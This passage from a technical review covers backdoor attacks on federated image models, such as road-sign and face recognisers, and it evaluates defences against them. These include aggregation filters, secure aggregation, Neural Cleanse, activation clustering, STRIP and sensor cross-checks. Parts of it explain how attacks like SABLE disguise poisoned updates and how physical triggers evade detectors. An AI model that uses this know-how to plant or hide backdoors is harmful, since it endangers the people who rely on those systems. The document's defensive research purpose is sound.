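In a test run by its own developers, FilterFL did best by far. Trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and FLAME worked fairly well when the clients held similar data and hardly at all when their data differed greatly. Krum blocked the backdoor in every case, but it used only one client's update per round, and its clean accuracy fell from 85% when clients held similar data to 39% when their data was very uneven. A reviewer judging a fleet spread over several climates should not rely on a filter's results from evenly distributed data.

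### SABLE's semantic triggers

The main test of these rules with realistic trigger objects is SABLE, an attack that Herath, Zhao and Bagchi introduced in *Beyond Corner Patches* and later used in their study of mask and sunglasses colours. Each malicious client trains on pairs of images, in which the original keeps its correct label and a copy with the trigger edited in gets the target label. The training also pushes the network's internal representations of the two images apart, so that the network responds to the trigger object and not to the face or background.

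SABLE also makes the malicious update resemble an honest one. Its training penalises large departures from the global model and, like Neurotoxin, reduces changes to the parameters that matter most for clean images.

The researchers simulated eight clients, two of them malicious, and all eight took part in every round. The clients held different mixes of classes. One task was to recognise four hair colours in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with 1,000 training images per client. An image-editing model added sunglasses to 300 images on each malicious client, and the target label was "black hair". The other task used German road signs, with 500 training images per client. Each malicious client had 100 images of stop signs with a small blue hat edited in above the sign, and these were labelled as a different sign.

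The researchers compared SABLE with a simpler attack, based on the work of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, that trained on clean and triggered images without disguising or enlarging its update. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the last ten rounds of several runs. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are standard image networks.

| Rule | Hair colour, ResNet-18: simpler attack / SABLE | Hair colour, VGG-16: simpler attack / SABLE | Road signs, VGG-16: simpler attack / SABLE |
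|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77.2% / 81.3% | 91.6% / 91.7% | 96.6% / 100.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% / 86.5% | 84.7% / 83.6% | 97.8% / 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% / 84.5% | 79.1% / 94.5% | 63.4% / 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3% / 59.8% | 70.3% / 80.2% | 98.8% / 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% / 87.8% | 57.6% / 78.1% | 89.8% / 90.0% |

Without a filter, the two attacks were about equally successful. Multi-Krum weakened the simpler attack in all three tests, but it did not weaken SABLE in the two hair colour tests and barely weakened it in the road sign test. Both attacks used the same kind of semantic trigger, so this difference must come from how the malicious clients trained. FLAME was the only rule that weakened SABLE in both hair colour tests, but it had almost no effect on either attack in the road sign test.

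SABLE lowered clean accuracy under Multi-Krum. On the hair colour task with ResNet-18, accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only the six honest clients took part. An operator with a reliable earlier figure would probably notice such a drop. On road signs, accuracy fell by about four points.

SABLE's success rate under Multi-Krum was a few points higher than under plain averaging in both hair colour tests. These differences are within the variation between runs and rounds, but Multi-Krum could plausibly have caused them. If it keeps four of eight updates, including both malicious ones, the attacker's share of the average rises from a quarter to a half. In a separate test with ten clients, Multi-Krum also gave SABLE its highest success rate when few clients were malicious. With four malicious clients, SABLE succeeded every time under plain averaging, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum.

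None of the experiments in *Beyond Corner Patches* used a patch, so they cannot support its conclusion that testing defences only with artificial patches substantially underestimates the danger of semantic triggers. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that patches are hard to filter too. On the same road-sign dataset, with α = 0.5, their digital trigger succeeded 97.3% of the time under Multi-Krum, 91.6% under trimmed mean and 66.8% under FLAME.

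FilterFL, the exception, reduced the digital trigger's success rate to 0.1%, but SABLE's trigger still succeeded 90.0% of the time. Differences between the triggers may explain part of this gap, but so may differences between the federations. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a tenth of the clients were malicious and the server selected clients at random, whereas in SABLE's federation a quarter of the clients were malicious in every round. Even before any attack, the model trained with FilterFL in the SABLE experiment reached only 78.9% accuracy on road signs with six honest clients. Testing a patch and a hat in the same federation would separate the effect of the trigger from that of the federation.

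*Beyond Corner Patches* reports the clean accuracy of models trained only by honest clients, but not how often those models assign the target label to triggered images. Some of SABLE's success may therefore not come from the backdoor.

The results cover only edited images in a simulated federation, and the researchers leave tests with printed signs and real accessories to future work. The results are most relevant to a small group of organisations, where two malicious members could supply a quarter of every average. In the hypothetical fleet, a malicious vehicle that passes the filter still supplies only about a thousandth of the average.

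### Honest clients that look suspicious

A filter that discards unusual updates will also discard some updates from honest clients. If 30 of the 1,000 vehicles in a round come from a snowy region, their updates may point in a different direction from the rest. FLAME keeps only the majority group, so it could exclude these vehicles round after round, and the model would never learn to read signs covered in snow. Overall accuracy would hardly change because few test images show snow.

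Two experiments show how large the loss can be. When Yang and colleagues left out FilterFL's second stage, accuracy on road signs fell from 96.4% to 85.5%, even though the clients held similar data. They attribute the loss to the wrongful exclusion of honest clients. In the SABLE experiment with only honest clients, accuracy was 78.9% under FilterFL and 96.8% under plain averaging. This 18-point loss brought no benefit, since there was no attack to stop.

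With a physical trigger, discarding honest clients can also strengthen the backdoor. Vehicles that regularly pass a stop sign with a sticker on it, like client D in the example, send updates that weaken the backdoor, but these updates may look unusual because few other vehicles have encountered the sticker. Nobody has measured how often filters remove such clients.

To check whether the filter is discarding updates from honest clients, an operator can record which clients' updates it discards, grouped by region, device type or hospital. If it keeps discarding updates from the same group, the operator should test the model separately on that group's data before concluding that its members are malicious.

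### What secure aggregation hides

The filters above need to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. In a common method, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose that three clients hold the values 2, 5 and 1. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share −15, and the second and third share 7. The clients then send

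2 + 40 − 15 = 27
5 − 40 + 7 = −28
1 + 15 − 7 = 9

The random numbers cancel out, so the server gets the correct sum, 8, but it cannot recover any client's value from the numbers it receives. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this provably prevents anyone from auditing individual updates. The protection is useful because an update can reveal information about the client's data.

A server that sees only the sum of the clients' updates can still add noise to it, but cannot sort the clients' values for trimmed mean, measure distances between updates for Krum, or calculate trust scores for FLTrust. In Gboard, the clients clip their own updates, but an attacker who controls a client can skip the clipping.

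FilterFL's first two stages need only the old and new global models, so a server could perhaps run those stages to find a suspicious pattern and reject the whole round. The server could not tell which client was responsible. In the invented fleet, 63% of rounds include a malicious vehicle, so rejecting every affected round would waste most of the training.

Sun and colleagues suggested using range proofs to enforce clipping without revealing the updates. A range proof is a cryptographic proof that a hidden number lies within a stated range. A client could use one to show that its update's length is within the clipping limit. In 2019, making such proofs efficient enough for federated learning was still an open problem. Even an efficient proof would only enforce the limit, so it would not stop an attack like SABLE, which is designed to stay close to the global model.

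Trusted hardware could support more of the filters. Google's newest system for Gboard computes updates inside protected areas of its servers' processors. A program running there could compare individual updates and release only the combined model, without showing the individual updates to the operator. The operator would have to trust the hardware, and the comparison would still miss malicious updates that resemble honest ones.

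Nguyen and colleagues developed a version of FLAME that hides individual updates from the server during filtering. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's inputs.

Another approach moves the defence to the clients. In *Fend for Yourself!*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues argue that defences relying on a trusted server conflict with privacy-preserving technology. In their method, each honest client uses what it learned in earlier rounds to clean the global model it downloads. They developed the method for graph data, such as networks of linked records, so their work is not direct evidence about systems that use cameras or microphones.

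### What each defence requires

The table compares the defences for an operator choosing between them. It lists the extra time each defence added, which Yang and colleagues measured with CIFAR-100 images and ten clients per round. Normal training took 1.3 seconds per client. None of the studies in this section tested a physical trigger or a running federation, so the last column shows whether an operator could use the defence, not whether it would stop such a trigger.

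| Defence | What the server must see | Cost | Use in a deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | The length of each update | Very little computation; no loss of accuracy in the test by Shejwalkar and colleagues | Practical; with secure aggregation, clients must clip their own updates or prove their length |
| Added noise | Only the sum of the updates | About 0.06 seconds; accuracy falls as noise increases | Practical, including with secure aggregation |
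| Trimmed mean | Every update | About 0.07 seconds; needs a guess at the number of malicious clients | Practical without secure aggregation, but weak when clients differ |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | Every update | 0.7 and 1.4 seconds; 45 comparisons for ten clients, 499,500 for 1,000 | Best suited to small federations with similar clients and no secure aggregation |
| FLAME | Every update | 1.1 seconds; may exclude honest minorities | Possible if most clients are honest and similar; a version with multi-party computation hides the updates |
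| FLTrust | Every update and a small trusted dataset | Collecting the data and computing an extra update each round | Possible if the trusted data represent all groups of clients |
| FilterFL | Every client's model and a clean earlier global model | 3.9 seconds; a large loss of accuracy in the SABLE road-sign test | Possible for image models without secure aggregation, after a trial with honest clients |

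## Searching data, models and inputs for the trigger

A defender can still catch a backdoor that has passed the server's filters, because the backdoor leaves traces in the poisoned training examples, the finished model and the inputs that set it off. Four methods from 2018 and 2019 search for these traces. They all worked well on triggers edited into images but badly on photographs of people wearing real objects as triggers.

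### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the finished model and a set of correctly labelled images. They assume that a backdoor creates a shortcut: one small pattern, added to any image, is enough to produce the target label, while every other label requires a much larger change. The method has three steps:

1. For a given label yₜ, the defender searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The search minimises

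   ℓ(yₜ, f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ)) + λ · |m|

   over clean images x, where f is the model. The first term is small when the altered images get the label yₜ, and the second penalises large masks.
2. The defender repeats the search for every label.
3. The defender compares the sizes of the masks. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. A label with an unusually small mask and an index above 2 is suspect.

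Suppose the masks for five labels have sizes 110, 105, 100, 95 and 30. The median is 100 and the median distance from it is 5, so the last label has an index of 70 / 7.4, or about 9.4. If its mask size were 90 instead, the index would be 1.3 and the model would pass.

In the original tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and the matching clean models scored below 2. The triggers were digital and covered 1% to 7% of the image. The method wrongly flagged 23 labels in a model that recognised 1,283 people.

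### Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures

A network may give the same label to a real speed limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker, but it recognises the first by features of speed limit signs and the second by features of stop signs together with the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use this difference to find poisoned training images.

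Activation clustering runs each training image through the trained network and records the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its answer. For each label, it then compresses the activations of that label's images to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters.

The split always yields two clusters, even for a clean label, so the defender has to judge whether one is poisoned. A clean label's images tend to split into clusters of similar size, which makes a small cluster suspicious. A slower check is to retrain the model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify those images. If it classifies most of them as stop signs, their speed limit labels were probably false. The defender can also look at the images. In a test with American road signs, a mosaic of the suspect cluster clearly showed stop signs with a sticky note edited onto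 them.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rank the images instead of clustering them. If R(xᵢ) is the network's internal representation of image i and R̄ is the average over all images with the same label, the image's outlier score is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where v is the direction in which the representations vary most. If the poisoned images form a distinct group, v points roughly from the clean group towards it, and the poisoned images get high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have poisoned, and retrains.

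With CIFAR-10 photographs, 250 edited images were enough for a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. Removing the outliers often brought the rate to within one percentage point of a clean model's. Tran and colleagues also prove that the two groups are separable if the distance between their averages is at least

σ · √(6 / ε)

Here ε is the poisoned share of the label's images, which must be below one half, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The groups must be further apart when poisoned images are rarer. At a share of 5%, they must be 11σ apart.

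### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input as it reaches the deployed model. The device blends the input with several randomly chosen clean images and classifies each blend. The predicted label should vary across blends for an ordinary photograph of a face, whereas blends of a photograph with a strong trigger should all get the target label.

To measure the variation, the device computes the entropy of the model's class probabilities pᵢ for each blend,

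H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

and averages it over the blends. With ten possible people, an even spread of probability gives 3.3 bits, and a probability of 99% for one person gives about 0.1. The device flags an input whose average falls below a threshold. In tests with digital triggers on three image collections, the method missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs when set to flag 1% of clean ones. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended it to text and audio.

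STRIP assumes that the trigger remains visible after blending and that it works on any image. An attacker who only wants stop signs misread does not need a trigger that works on any image.

### The four methods on photographed objects

Wenger and colleagues ran the original code for all four methods on their face recognition models with a poisoning rate of 25%. They left out the earrings, which had been unsuccessful as a trigger. The table shows the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged and the share of poisoned or triggered photographs that the other three methods found.

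| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Neural Cleanse missed every model with a bandana or tattoo trigger. It looks for unusually small masks, but a bandana covers much of the face, so a mask that imitates it is not unusually small. *FaceHack* (2020) cites earlier evidence that Neural Cleanse does poorly when the trigger covers more than 6% of the image. Neural Cleanse had caught two digital triggers that covered 7%, but only because much smaller patterns also set off those backdoors.

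The tattoos' changing position may explain why Neural Cleanse fails on them, though their size does not. The method looks for one pattern at fixed pixels, while a tattoo shifts and tilts with the head. Stickers and tape move too, but their plain, bright shapes may be easier to imitate. Neural Cleanse also fails on triggers that are not objects. In *FaceHack*, the triggers were facial characteristics such as arched eyebrows, and Neural Cleanse identified the wrong target label for seven of eight models. According to Wang, Mei and colleagues in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, methods of this kind assume a fixed pattern in the image and so miss triggers such as a change in the image's style.

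STRIP failed because blending made the trigger objects fainter. A pure white digital square stays conspicuous at half strength, but a thin tattoo on skin nearly disappears, so the model's predictions vary as they would for an ordinary photograph. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, STRIP detected only 11% of the photographs with outlined tattoos.

According to Wenger and colleagues, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures perform poorly because real objects resemble things the network has already learned from clean photographs, so poisoned and clean images activate many of the same neurons. In the last fully connected layer, the correlation between their activations ranged from 0.33 to 0.74, depending on the object.

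This explanation fits the results poorly. It predicts that sunglasses would be the easiest trigger to find, because they had the lowest correlation, 0.33. But Spectral Signatures found 41% of the images with sunglasses, the same share as for white tape, which had a correlation of 0.68. The table of correlations also includes no digital trigger for comparison.

Both methods also assume that poisoned images are a minority of the examples with the target label. The attack broke this assumption, which probably contributed to the poor results. With about 430 clean photographs of ten people, the target label had roughly 43 clean examples and all 140 poisoned ones. A defender who treats the smaller cluster as poisoned would throw out the clean photographs, and the proof for Spectral Signatures does not apply when more than half of a label's examples are poisoned. Activation Clustering had a false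 positive rate of 58% to 74% and flagged clean photographs at a higher rate than poisoned ones.

Spectral Signatures flagged 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, but this may be no better than chance, because Wenger and colleagues give no false positive rate. When they removed the flagged photographs and retrained, the attack success rate fell by less than two percentage points. This is unsurprising, because removing 43% of 140 poisoned photographs leaves about 80, which is still 16% of the training data.

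The results for these two methods are therefore weak evidence about a large federation, where poisoned images would be a small minority of the images with any given label. The failures of Neural Cleanse and STRIP depend less on the poisoning rate, so they are more likely to recur. All the results come from ten people's faces and from networks that Wenger and colleagues only partly retrained.

They did not test Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean images barely activate, because they assumed the defender had no trusted clean data. The operator of a federation may have some, but Wang, Yao and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning quickly lowered accuracy on German road signs.

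### Later methods

Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, adapted the idea behind Neural Cleanse to search for real objects. They first compute a pattern that produces the suspected label, penalizing edges so that the pattern looks more like a solid object. Then, for each accessory in a collection of pictures, they find the position and size that best match the pattern and paste the accessory there on clean photographs. The accessory that most often produces the suspected label is the likely trigger.

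They tested this on 50 backdoored networks, whose triggers were sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and false moustaches. In 74% of cases, the five highest-ranked accessories included one of the right type and colour, compared with 56% for trying every accessory at many positions without computing a pattern first. Adding 101 unrelated objects to the collection lowered these figures to 68% and 38%. When the trigger was a combination of two objects, the method identified it in only 20% of cases, although the combinations it proposed set off the backdoor 89% of the time on average.

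The method is much worse at deciding whether a network has a backdoor. In a test on ten backdoored and ten clean networks, it flagged 94% of the backdoored ones and 50% of the clean ones. The 94% can't come from counting each network once, since that would give a multiple of 10%. Raj and colleagues interpret the false alarms as accidental backdoors, but a clean network may also assign most masked faces to the same person because the mask hides what distinguishes them. Either way, an operator would have to investigate half of its clean models. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

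Although the paper is about physical triggers, Raj and colleagues pasted the accessories onto the faces in both training and testing. Their collection also contained the same five types of accessory that the attacker used. The search would not find a type of trigger missing from the collection, such as a tattoo if the collection held only hats and glasses.

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) proposes TRACE, a run-time method for object detectors. One of its two checks faintly blends different backgrounds into the image. The detector's confidence in an ordinary object changes with the background, while its confidence in a trigger object hardly changes. Confidence in stop signs is just as stable because of their uniform shape and colour, so TRACE compares suspicious objects with reference pictures to rule out such cases.

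The second check looks for triggers that make objects disappear. TRACE pastes a small picture of a stop sign at many places in the image. A detector normally recognises the sign everywhere, but its confidence drops sharply near such a trigger. When the picture covers the trigger, the confidence recovers and the hidden object may reappear.

The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with 0.5 being chance. On COCO photographs, TRACE averaged 0.82 and 0.85 for two types of detector, while STRIP scored 0.53 and 0.55. TRACE scored between 0.75 and 0.82 on three detectors against the attack most like a physical one, which uses ordinary features of the scene as its trigger. These results are on benchmark images, so they do not show how well TRACE would detect a physical trigger in real conditions,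 such as a printed shirt filmed in the rain.

Reviewers should also be wary when a new defence beats STRIP, because STRIP misses most physical triggers. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, found that STRIP was the second most popular baseline in the 183 defence papers they reviewed. More than 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, whose images are too small to show a realistic object in any detail, and hardly any of the papers reported running times.

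### Where each search could run

In a federation, no single party has everything these methods need. The server has the global model but no client data, the clients have data but may be malicious, and the triggered input reaches only the deployed device.

The server can run Neural Cleanse or the accessory search on the global model. Neither needs individual updates, so both work with secure aggregation, but they do need clean, correctly labelled images. Raj and colleagues used 200, which an operator could collect from volunteers. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours, for the model that recognises 1,283 people, and a shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours. At 14.6 seconds per label, checking 43 types of road sign would take about ten minutes, so an operator could check every release, though perhaps not every round.

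Honest clients' updates could weaken a backdoor enough to hide it from this search. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that changes the label of more than 99% of images. If a backdoor works only half the time, reaching that level may take a larger pattern, which stands out less from the patterns found for other labels. Even if the search correctly detected a backdoor, it would not identify the client responsible.

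Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures need the training images and their labels, so they would have to run on the clients. A malicious client can skip the check or report a false result, but an honest client can still use the check to discover that someone else, such as a dishonest labelling company, has poisoned its data. Vehicles would have too few images for this. In the invented fleet, 1,000 images of 43 types of sign leave about 23 per label, whereas Tran and colleagues had 5,000 per label. A hospital with a large archive is a better place for the search, and its doctors could look through the suspicious scans. The labelling company's customers could also ask it to check all the data it handles.

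A program in the protected hardware of Google's newest system could also compare the activations of examples from all clients, but poisoned examples would be rare. If the fleet used such a system and 2% of its 100 million images carried the target label, the attacker's 30,000 images would make up 1.5% of the images with that label. The proof for Spectral Signatures would then require the clean and poisoned groups to be 20σ apart, almost twice the distance needed when 5% are poisoned.

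STRIP and TRACE belong on the deployed device and need no training data, but they multiply the computation. With 50 blended backgrounds per image, a camera that takes 30 images per second would need 1,500 extra detector runs per second. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists delay and false alarms as drawbacks of run-time checks in general.

STRIP would overwhelm a large fleet with false alarms. If each of the 100,000 vehicles read 100 signs a day and STRIP flagged 5% of clean readings, it would raise about 500,000 false alarms a day. If 1,000 vehicles a day passed a stop sign with the attacker's sticker and STRIP detected 40% of these cases, about its detection rate for sunglasses, it would raise 400 genuine alarms, fewer than one in 1,000 of the total.

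The operator could still find the sticker by sorting the alarms by place. An ordinary sign with 1,000 readings a day would produce about 50 alarms, and the sign with the sticker about 400. The alarms would cluster there because a sticker stays where the attacker put it, while a digital trigger need not leave such a pattern. The vehicles would have to report where each alarm occurred, and the operator would have to reconcile that with its privacy promises. The method would not work for a trigger that moves, such as a T-shirt.

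### Checking one sensor against another

A device with several sensors can check whether they disagree, which requires no knowledge of the trigger. If the camera detects nothing on the road but the radar detects an obstacle 20 metres ahead, at least one of them is wrong.

How the vehicle should respond when its camera and radar disagree depends on the attack. Braking when either sensor reports an obstacle protects a pedestrian whose shirt makes the camera miss them. If the camera misses the wearer 60% of the time, as in the tests with a real printed shirt, and the radar independently misses 10% of pedestrians, both fail in 6% of cases. But the same rule lets an attacker stop the vehicle by making either sensor report something that isn't there. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents these false stops but makes it more dangerous when one sensor misses a pedestrian.

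The strongest physical evidence comes from the LiDAR malware experiment, in which working cameras did not keep the vehicle from hitting the deleted obstacle. The experiment shows that a vehicle can carry a second, working sensor and still not use it to prevent a collision, but it does not show that a cross-check would have failed. An assessor should therefore disturb one sensor at a time and observe what the whole vehicle does, instead of counting sensors.

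The check also fails if both sensors are wrong for the same reason. A second camera would record the same sticker, and a copy of the same model would make the same mistake. Malicious clients that supplied data for both a camera model and a radar model could also have poisoned each one separately, so a second model trained outside the federation would be safer.

Readings from a single machine can also be checked against each other. In the aircraft-engine experiment, the trigger was a sudden drop in one temperature. A real drop of that size would normally change pressures or temperatures elsewhere in the engine, so software could compare the readings before the model used them. An attacker who could falsify all the related readings would defeat this check.

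Road signs are harder to cross-check because radar cannot read them, and LiDAR can measure a sign's shape but may not resolve its text. The vehicle could instead compare what the camera detects with a map of known stop signs. A temporary stop sign at roadworks would be missing from the map, so the vehicle would have to rely on its camera there.

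## Testing a defence outside simulation and watching it in use

Most defence results so far come from simulations on benchmark images, often run by the researchers who designed the defence. An operator that wants to rely on a defence has to retest it under conditions closer to those of its own system. The operator also has to keep checking after release, because a backdoor stays inactive until someone shows a device the trigger.

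### Why published results look better than they should

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers that propose defences for federated learning and found six recurring faults in the experiments.

| Fault | How common | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% of papers used only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits | The model resists poisoning with or without the defence |
| Similar clients | About 50% | Honest updates lie close together, so malicious ones stand out |
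| Slow training method | About 40% | The attacker gets more rounds in which to do damage |
| Small federations | Only 24% tested a cross-device federation | A defence may need a history that most phones do not have |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | The attack is weak even without a defence |
| Overall accuracy only | All but 4% | Harm to particular clients goes unnoticed |

Unlike the other faults, a slow training method makes the attack look stronger. In one study, where training needed 2,000 rounds, an attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues switched to federated averaging, which needed 50 rounds, the same attack lowered it from 98% to 96%. Researchers who introduced a faster training method together with a defence could credit the defence with the whole improvement.

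They also re-tested trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious. On MNIST, accuracy fell by less than 1%, but on CIFAR-10 photographs it fell by up to 50%. On small pictures of clothing, accuracy under attack was 80% when the clients' data differed moderately and 59% when they differed greatly. A stronger attack reduced the 59% to 51%. A paper could therefore have presented trimmed mean as an excellent defence or a useless one, depending on the dataset, how much the clients' data differed and the attack.

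Overall accuracy can hide low accuracy on rare classes. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the images from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, but the average over the classes was 52%. Under attack, the two figures were 48% and 27%. Stop signs make up little of what a vehicle's camera records, so an operator needs to measure accuracy for each type of sign.

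The re-tests show how much the set-up matters, but they do not measure how well any defence stops a backdoor, because all these attacks aimed to lower accuracy in general. The 20% share of malicious clients is also 200 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for data poisoning in large federations.

Research on backdoor defences in general has similar problems. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues write that researchers almost never test an attacker who knows the defence, although by their own count about 58% of 183 papers do. Most of the papers do not discuss how the defence affects an unattacked model.

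Abad and colleagues' own experiments show why that omission matters. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, Metasift, a method that screens data before training, kept clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80% and reduced attack success to 1% or less. On CIFAR-100, which has smaller photographs, clean accuracy with Metasift averaged 12.6% even without an attack. They used each defence's default settings, so tuning might have helped, but an operator would first have to discover the problem.

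Papers on backdoors in federated learning are especially hard to compare. Dao and colleagues found that researchers differ in how uneven they make the clients, which version of federated averaging they use and how they decide when malicious clients take part. They also found that the published code for an attack called 3DFed contains a version of the defence DeepSight that calculates distances wrongly. This error made DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates, so 3DFed probably looked better at evading it than it was.

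Their own tests show how much the attacker's schedule can change the ranking of defences. In the repeated attack, which ran for 300 rounds, malicious clients poisoned their updates whenever the server selected them. In the single attack, they all sent enlarged updates in one round. The table gives success rates for a fixed pattern edited into CIFAR-10 images, averaged over 30 rounds.

| Rule | Repeated attack | Single attack |
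|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Norm bounding | 48.9% | 0.0% |

Trimmed mean almost eliminated the single attack but failed against the repeated one. Krum almost eliminated the repeated attack but failed against the single one, because the enlarged updates lay closer to each other than to the honest updates, and Krum favours updates with close neighbours. A reviewer who saw results for only one of the attacks could choose the wrong rule.

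Multi-Krum was the best of the methods for detecting malicious updates. In the repeated attack, it removed 83% of them and reduced the attack's success rate to 12.2%. However, Dao and colleagues told the server how many malicious updates each round contained, which a real operator would not know.

### From edited images to the live system

An operator can approach real conditions in five steps.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
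|---|---|---|
| Edited images | Whether the defence works at all, over thousands of cheap trials | Whether a sensor would record the trigger that way |
| Photographed or recorded triggers | The effect of real light, angles, folds and room acoustics | How the deployed device would process the scene |
| Replay through the real sensor | The effect of the device's own lens or microphone, compression and cropping | Whether the backdoor would survive averaging |
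| Small federation on real devices | The effect of slow devices, lost connections and the actual client software | Dilution among thousands of clients |
| Trial alongside the live system | False alarms and excluded clients under real conditions | Whether the defence stops an attack, unless testers stage one separately |

Simple tests are still worth running because, as Abad and colleagues warn, a defence that works in the hardest conditions may fail in simpler ones. In their experiments, the plain *BadNets* trigger had a success rate of 93.8% against one clustering defence.

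The next test uses photographs of real triggers, because results on edited images may not carry over to them. Wenger and colleagues found that four defences performed poorly on real sunglasses, tattoos and bandanas. For sensors other than cameras, an operator may have to make its own recordings because, as Mitra and colleagues note, research on federated backdoors has largely dealt with images.

In a replay test, the operator shows recorded scenes to the deployed camera on a screen, or plays recorded sounds to the microphone through a loudspeaker, and saves the data as they enter the model. The operator can then test every version of the model on exactly the same recordings. But a screen is much dimmer than sunlight and cannot reproduce the glare of a laser. Ordinary loudspeakers cannot play most ultrasound, and a LiDAR would only measure the distance to the screen's flat surface. Testing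 these kinds of triggers requires the real light source, sound source or object.

### Federations on real devices

Few researchers have attacked a federated learning system outside a simulation. Shi and colleagues ran their backdoor on four federated learning platforms and wrote that most, if not all, earlier attacks had not been tested this way. Their test used real platform software but no sensors.

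*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) goes a little further than an ordinary simulation by testing a defence against poisoned updates with 12 clients, each in its own software container, that communicated with the server over a network protocol. Containers can reveal communication faults that a single program would hide, but they do not reproduce problems such as an overheating phone or a dirty camera lens.

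Huang, Iskandarov and colleagues (2024) ran federated learning on separate physical devices in *Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments*. A Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, was the server, and up to five small NVIDIA computers were the clients. The clients learned to recognise attacks on industrial control systems from a public dataset of 7,326 network records. One malicious client had many false labels, and the researchers compared federations of three, four and five clients. The malicious client's own model did worst throughout, and adding honest clients reduced the damage to the shared model.

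This evidence comes from a running federation, but a very small one, and the attack was not a backdoor because the false labels had no trigger. The devices also did not collect their training data with their own sensors. The averaging formula already predicts that additional clients weaken the attack, so testing on hardware added little to that finding.

*Demo* (2025) presents a testbed of Raspberry Pi and NVIDIA computers for federations without a central server, and *Where is the Testbed for my Federated Learning Research?* (2024) presents one that includes Android phones. Both testbeds record energy use, and the second also measures training time, memory and network traffic. A defender could use such testbeds to check whether a filter is too slow for real clients.

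No published test seems to have used a federation of real devices whose own sensors recorded the trigger. A first test could be small, with ten cameras in different rooms training on the images they record. One of the ten would be a malicious client whose photographs show a marked object under a false label. To imitate the hypothetical fleet of vehicles, the testers would have to reduce that client's weight from a tenth to a thousandth.

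The last step is to run the defence alongside the live system, where it examines real updates without yet changing the model. If it would have excluded a third of the clients from one region, the operator learns this before the exclusion affects those users. Testers should stage attacks only in a separate copy of the federation, with volunteers' devices and a model that never reaches customers.

### Controls

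Besides a clean model for comparison, testers need the same scenes with and without the object. Suppose they count how often each model gives the target label and get these invented results:

| | Object absent | Object present |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 3% | 25% |
| Poisoned model | 4% | 80% |

The object raises the rate by 22 percentage points without poisoning and by 76 points in the poisoned model, so poisoning accounts for about 54 points of the increase.

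The choice of clean model affects this result. If the clean model never saw the object in training, it may differ from the poisoned one only because the malicious clients' photographs came from an unfamiliar camera or room. Testers should therefore train a second clean model on the same photographs with correct labels. That model will probably learn to ignore the object, so its rate may be lower than that of a model that never saw it, and testers should report both rates.

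The test scenes must come from places and people that do not appear in the training data. Splitting one pool of photographs at random does not ensure this, because two pictures taken a second apart could end up one in the training set and the other in the test set. Testers should also set aside some scenes until they have finished adjusting the defence.

The attacker in the test has to know the defence. FLDetector, for example, predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients that deviate too far. Khan and colleagues designed an attack whose updates stayed close to those predictions. On three image datasets, FLDetector missed every malicious client in 12 of 24 set-ups. In one set-up it also removed 62% of the honest clients. On a fourth dataset, it missed all the malicious clients even before the researchers adapted the attack, so those results can't be used to judge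 the effect of adaptation.

Finally, testers should run the defence with no attack and measure accuracy for each client and class. If the defence is a filter, they should also count the honest clients it rejects in rounds without a malicious client.

### How many trials are enough

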